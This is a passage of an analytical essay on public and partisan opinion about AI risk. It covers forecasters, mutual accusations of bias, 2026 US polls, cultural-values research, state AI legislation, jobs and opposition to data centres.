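Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to give less weight to the view that AI will improve slowly. It is weaker evidence about whether capable AI will turn on people, because someone can correctly predict how fast AI learns mathematics and still be wrong about what AI will do with that ability.

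### Accusing the other side of bias

People on both sides explain their opponents' views by identity or money. The *Washington Post* article quoted critics who thought warnings about extinction sounded "closer to a religion than research". A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suspected AI safety researchers of bias because, if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history. The commenter thought the superforecasters had less to lose by changing their minds. On the other side, *AI is not normal technology* attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to wishful thinking, although its author admits to sharing the wish.

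These suspicions are reasonable but incomplete. A researcher at an institute devoted to preventing extinction would lose colleagues, and perhaps a salary, by deciding that the danger was small. But a scholar known for exposing AI hype would also have something to lose by announcing that AI might kill everyone. A wrong prediction of doom would damage superforecasters' reputation for being level-headed.

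AI companies also have business reasons both to stress the danger and to play it down. Critics say that fear of superintelligence suits these companies because it advertises the power of their products, and executives of several of them signed a 2023 statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But the same fear could lead governments to restrict the companies or shut down their research. Executives can be accused of seeking sales whether they play the danger up or down, and if either position counts as evidence of that motive, the motive explains very little about which one they take.

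A person's motive for making an argument doesn't make the argument wrong. Whether training can give an AI reliable goals and whether companies cut corners in a race depend on how training works and how companies behave.

Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word for something. An outsider can check the logic of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but has to take a bare forecast of 20% or 0.12% mostly on trust. Readers can then sensibly ask what the forecaster has to lose, how good their record is and whether they have ever said something unwelcome to their own side.

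One reaction to Hoes and Gilardi's experiments is a good example of how to do this. Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post by a writer who takes that risk seriously, calls the phrase obnoxious and concludes that Hoes was, if anything, biased against people who worry about extinction. But her result favoured them, so her apparent bias was a reason to trust it more.

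## American parties and the public on AI

Most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is developing too fast, so concern about AI is a weaker predictor of how an American votes than views on climate change are. Democrats now worry about AI more than Republicans do, though they worried less a few years ago. The parties disagree most about the government and companies in charge of AI.

### The polls of autumn 2026

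In late September 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI in the United States. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought it was developing too fast, a view held by 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties.

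A poll for The Economist taken the week before found a sharper division, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In a Politico poll that month, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes respondents as split over whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind other countries, to reduce that risk. Donald Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

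The table compares these results with those of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults, and a poll by Navigator Research. The last column gives the chance that someone with that opinion would be a Democrat if the country had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

| Opinion | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap | Chance of being a Democrat |
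| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53 | 29 | 24 | 65% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76 | 54 | 22 | 58% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 80 | 58 | 22 | 58% |
| Opposes new data centres in own area (Annenberg) | 69 | 54 | 15 | 56% |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg) | 41 | 36 | 5 | 53% |
| There should be more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 63 | 59 | 4 | 52% |

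The same calculation gave 51% for the view that GM food is unhealthy and 75% for a preference for renewable energy over fossil fuels. For most opinions about AI, the figure is closer to 51%.

### Why different questions give different gaps

YouGov's figures count only people who chose the strongest answer, "very serious". If many Republicans think the risks are serious but not "very serious", counting both answers together would show a smaller gap between the parties.

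Annenberg asked whether the government "has done" too little to regulate AI, which is partly a question about the Trump administration, while Navigator asked whether there should be more regulation. Republicans answered both questions almost the same way (58% and 59%), but 80% of Democrats said the government had done too little, compared with 63% who said there should be more regulation. The polls differ in other respects, including when they were taken, but Democrats' opinion of the people in office probably explains much of the difference.

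Answers also change when a poll question mentions a drawback. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Opinion was divided in Politico's poll, which, unlike the Fox News poll, mentioned that being careful might mean falling behind.

Republicans' greater concern with the AI race does not seem to come from believing that China is winning it. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats thought the US was ahead in AI. In both parties, more people thought China was ahead. The parties may value a lead differently. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be a disaster can accept more risk from AI than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about how dangerous AI is.

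A poll can produce partisan answers by offering only partisan options. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 84% of Republicans chose their own. AP-NORC let people answer that neither party could be trusted to do a good job, and 39% of adults did, more than chose either party.

Most people have little reason to treat AI as a test of loyalty, because it rarely decides their vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

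### Parties divide more over institutions than over AI

Annenberg published its results by party, age and use of AI, and the table compares the differences in percentage points. "Heavy users" had used AI many times, or almost every day, in the past month.

| Opinion | Democrats minus Republicans | Under 30 minus 65 and over | Non-users minus heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 5 | 17 | 25 |
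| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 22 | 4 | 8 |
| Opposes new data centres in own area | 15 | 13 | 4 |

People's expectations of AI depend more on their age and whether they use it than on their party. Their views of the government's record depend more on party than on age or AI use. Independents were also more pessimistic about AI's impact (46% negative) than Democrats or Republicans, which suggests that pessimism about AI is not mainly a Democratic trait, though only 157 independents took part.

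The YouGov result is the main evidence against this reading, because the parties were 24 points apart on whether AI's risks are "very serious". Some Democrats may have been thinking of the risks of AI under the current government and today's AI companies. When a September Quinnipiac poll asked Americans to compare people using AI with AI acting alone, many feared the people using it. Or the gap may have widened between July and September, when leading AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump opposed one. Annenberg could check whether it widened by repeating its question.

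### Democrats and Republicans have changed places

In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Tech Brew, 2025). Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that the parties were level by June 2025. The table adds figures on trust from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) and Annenberg's two 2026 surveys.

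| Opinion | Date | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats minus Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 | 46 | 59 | −13 |
| | 2025 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 | 54 | 70 | −16 |
| | 2026 | 74 | 61 | +13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | −1 |
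| | 2026 | 65 | 53 | +12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb–Mar 2026 | 77 | 53 | +24 |
| | Jun–Jul 2026 | 80 | 58 | +22 |
| Opposes new data centres in own area | Feb–Mar 2026 | 57 | 39 | +18 |
| | Jun–Jul 2026 | 69 | 54 | +15 |

A gap opened on companies over two years, and the gap on government reversed. Neither of the gaps Annenberg measured grew over four months of 2026. A change of two or three points could easily be due to chance, even though Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice.

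The reversal on government came after Trump replaced Joe Biden, much as credit and blame for COVID-19 depended on who was president. Pew's results on other governments also suggest that each party's support for AI regulation depended on who would do the regulating. In March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU.

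Opinions of the companies have also shifted along party lines. In a survey described by The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI's reputation was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also had better reputations among Republicans.

Trump's return cannot explain all of the change. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 20 points between 2021 and 2025, and 15 of those points came by 2023, while Biden was president. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is a more plausible cause of the earlier rise.

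Polls on this subject are hard to compare because their wording and answer options differ. In March 2025 most Republicans said they trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI, yet eleven months later 61% had little or no confidence in "the U.S. government" to do it. They may have lost trust, or they may have more trust in the country than in its government. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave an opinion. Among Pew's respondents who had a view, 75% said "too quickly", so the similar totals do not show that opinion was unchanged.

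### Cultural values and AI before ChatGPT

If people judge AI by their cultural worldview, that worldview should predict their attitudes to AI even after controlling for their politics. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, tested this in spring 2021 on 3,524 American adults and on 425 students, most of them technology workers, who were finishing a graduate course in AI.

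They measured individualism and egalitarianism with statements adapted from Kahan's scales, and added two more values, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. They then compared two statistical models of the public's answers. Both included age, income, political orientation and similar facts about each person, but only one included effects of the four values on attitudes to AI. The table shows how much of the variation each model explained.

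| Attitude | Without the values | With the values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will benefit me | 13% | 27% |
| AI will benefit society | 11% | 26% |
| AI should be used | 46% | 47% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 9% | 24% |
| Government should regulate AI | 8% | 20% |

Adding the values roughly doubled or more than doubled how much the model explained in every row except the one on whether AI should be used. In that row, both models already included the benefits people expected, which depended partly on the values.

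These effects are respectable, but they support cultural cognition less than they seem to. One of the four statements about technology was that it "has become dangerous and unmanageable". Anyone who agrees with that will probably distrust AI, so the link does little to explain why they distrust it. Another was that new technologies are more about making profits than improving lives. Someone who agrees with that is blaming companies rather than technology, yet the scale adds the two answers together.

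The two values taken from Kahan also didn't relate to attitudes as his theory would suggest. Egalitarians usually see more danger in industrial technologies, but in this survey they tended to support AI more, as individualists did. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated systems would weaken unfair hierarchies. Conservatives were less supportive than liberals of using AI, which fits Pew's polls from the same year, but they were also less supportive of government regulation. The exceptions were crime prediction and autonomous weapons, whose use conservatives supported more than liberals did.

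The researchers also looked for motivated reasoning among the students, whose careers gave them a reason to think well of AI. The students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did on a five-point scale, and the benefit of self-driving cars 1.29 points higher. But they rated systems that recommend products and posts 0.16 points lower, even though technology companies make a great deal of money from them. The students were also younger, richer, more often male and less sceptical of technology than the public, traits that were themselves associated with liking AI.

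Since 2021, Democrats have become more worried about AI, and Republicans have come to trust its makers more. Repeating the survey could show whether egalitarians have turned against AI in the same period. If they have, the link between people's values and their attitudes to AI may depend on who seems to control the technology.

### Four things that divide legislators

Politicians can make an issue partisan before most voters have thought about it, as they did with the HPV vaccine after its maker lobbied for it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) asked what triggers this for AI. They surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four state laws passed between 2019 and 2022.

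Among the legislators surveyed, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and about two-thirds of all respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately. The parties differed more on formal regulation, which 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferred, and on police use of AI, where 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, including about 43 Democrats, so small differences in these figures mean little.

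Jacobson and colleagues describe four "partisan triggers":

- Problem definition: what a bill's supporters say is wrong. Secrecy worried both parties, while racial bias split them.
- Policy tool: what the bill would do about it. Republicans accepted a duty to inform people more readily than a duty to report to the state.
- Stakeholders: who argues for and against. Academics tended to reassure both parties, while a contest between business and civil rights groups sent each party to its usual side.
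- Policy area: which existing field the bill falls into. A bill about policing inherits the arguments that the parties already have about policing.

Idaho's HB 118 of 2019 could easily have divided the parties. It dealt with software that scores defendants to help judges decide whom to release before trial. The first version required proof that such tools were free of bias. One legislator denied that the bias existed, and a spokesman for defence lawyers said the cash bail system's unfairness to the poor mattered more than "a theoretical potential problem" with algorithms.

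The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, then dropped the requirement about bias and instead stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a dispute over algorithms in Idaho's Medicaid programme, which helped legislators see the bill as about governments using software, not about being soft on crime. The final bill opened the tools' documents to the public, with no exception for trade secrets, and passed unanimously.

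The bill was motivated by financial interest as well as principle. The American Bail Coalition, whose members insure bail bonds, helped draft it. Those members would lose business if software led judges to release more people without bail.

Colorado's S 169 of 2021 required insurers to test whether their use of data and algorithms discriminated against protected groups, and to report the results. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations supported it. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or wanted drastic changes. No academics testified. Legislators argued about how much racial discrimination there was in insurance and whether the market or the government should deal with it. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

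The strength of the regulation does not explain the difference, because a tougher bill that Colorado passed a year later won some Republican votes. That bill temporarily stopped the police and schools from acquiring more facial recognition systems. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it.

In Idaho, supporters won over both parties by describing a new fault in the technology, its secrecy. In Colorado, supporters described AI as worsening an old wrong by institutions, and the existing partisan dispute over that wrong carried over to AI. Jacobson and colleagues think bipartisan action is generally more likely with the first kind of argument. If so, politicians have a reason to blame the technology even when they suspect that institutions are the bigger problem. Idaho's law required disclosure of how the software worked, but did not require anyone to fix it if it was biased.

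Four cases cannot establish this, especially because Jacobson and colleagues looked only at bills that became law. The cases also differed in their lobbying as well as their arguments. Idaho's Republicans might have been more willing to protect the software's trade secrets if the bail industry had stood to gain from it.

### Jobs

Many Americans in both parties expect AI to hurt employment, Democrats more so than Republicans. In Annenberg's summer survey, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected a negative effect on jobs over ten years, and only 12% of all adults expected a positive one. In the spring survey, about 48% of employed Democrats worried that AI could eliminate their job or cut their hours, compared with 31% of employed Republicans. But AP-NORC found that similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, so the parties disagree mostly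 about how AI will affect jobs.

Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose.

None of these questions was about whom to blame. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch and Stephanie Stewart about its poll for a story that Fortune published as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, imagined an endless line of self-driving trucks on the motorway. Stewart, a teacher in Utah, complained that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want". A pollster would count both as worried about AI, but only Theusch was talking mainly about the machines.

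Layoffs make it even harder to separate harm caused by AI from harm caused by institutions. Suppose a company dismisses 100 people, 30 because AI now does their work and 70 because sales have fallen. It may tell investors that AI made all 100 unnecessary, since that sounds better than admitting weak sales. Workers who believe the announcement will blame AI too much, while those who dismiss it as an excuse will blame AI too little. Even the 30 lost their jobs partly because managers chose to cut staff instead of finding them other work.

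Researchers could give people the same account of a layoff and vary whether the company cites AI or weak demand as the reason. They should ask people to rate separately how much they blame the AI, the employer and the economy, as in the survey on mass shootings. If Republicans and Democrats differed only in how much they blamed the employer, that would suggest an old disagreement about business rather than a new one about AI.

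### What party leaders say, and whether voters follow

Republican leaders have given fairly clear cues on AI. Vice President JD Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Trump has pushed to deregulate the industry and opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it.

But the people calling for a slowdown include the heads of the leading AI companies, who are not obvious Democrats. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed a call that Anthropic's Dario Amodei made in September. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's later plan for legislation as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, though a Democrat who distrusts AI companies might have made the same criticism.

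Neither party is united on AI. Many technology companies wanted a federal ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop the proposal. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has defended the states' right to pass such laws, which Trump wants to override. On the left, Bernie Sanders has called for a national halt to building data centres, while Democratic governors have often competed to attract them.

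Republican voters have not simply followed Trump on AI either. Politico's *Poll* (2026), a report on a survey published in May, says only 13% of his 2024 voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three-quarters wanted strict rules or at least broad principles. In September, only 31% of all adults approved of how he was handling AI.

Data centres are the clearest case of voters ignoring their leaders. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to building one nearby rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. The gap between the parties did not widen, so this is not polarisation. According to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire, there were 41 local ballot measures on restricting data centres in ten states in November 2026. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

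Those votes somewhat overstate national opposition, since such measures reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. They are also poor evidence of hostility to AI. Opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and they might object just as much to a smelter. In Annenberg's summer survey, 60% of heavy AI users opposed a data centre in their area, close to the 64% among people who never used AI.

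### What else could produce a party gap

Democrats and Republicans differ in age, sex, work and much else, so some of any gap between them may have nothing to do with party. Age adds few points to the gaps here. If the share of people under 30 were 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the share over 65 were 10 points lower, Annenberg's differences by age would account for 1.7 points of the party gap on AI's impact, a third of the total. They would account for only 0.4 points of the 22-point gap on whether the government has done too little.

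A better alternative explanation for that gap is that people judge the government by what they already believe about it, as they seem to have done over COVID-19. For example, a Democrat who thinks Trump's officials favour business has a reason to expect lax regulation of AI.

The reversal in confidence since 2024 does not show whether people are protecting their party or sincerely think it governs better. In either case, they should trust the government more when their party runs it.

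An experiment could come closer by first asking people how competent they think each party's officials are. Later, researchers would show everyone the same proposed rule for testing AI models, telling half that it came from the Trump administration and half that it came from Democrats in Congress, and ask whether the tests would catch a dangerous model. The same people would carry out the tests in both cases, so beliefs about competence should matter little. If Democrats and Republicans still disagreed about whether the tests would work, and swapped sides when the label changed, the result would be hard to explain without identity-protective reasoning.
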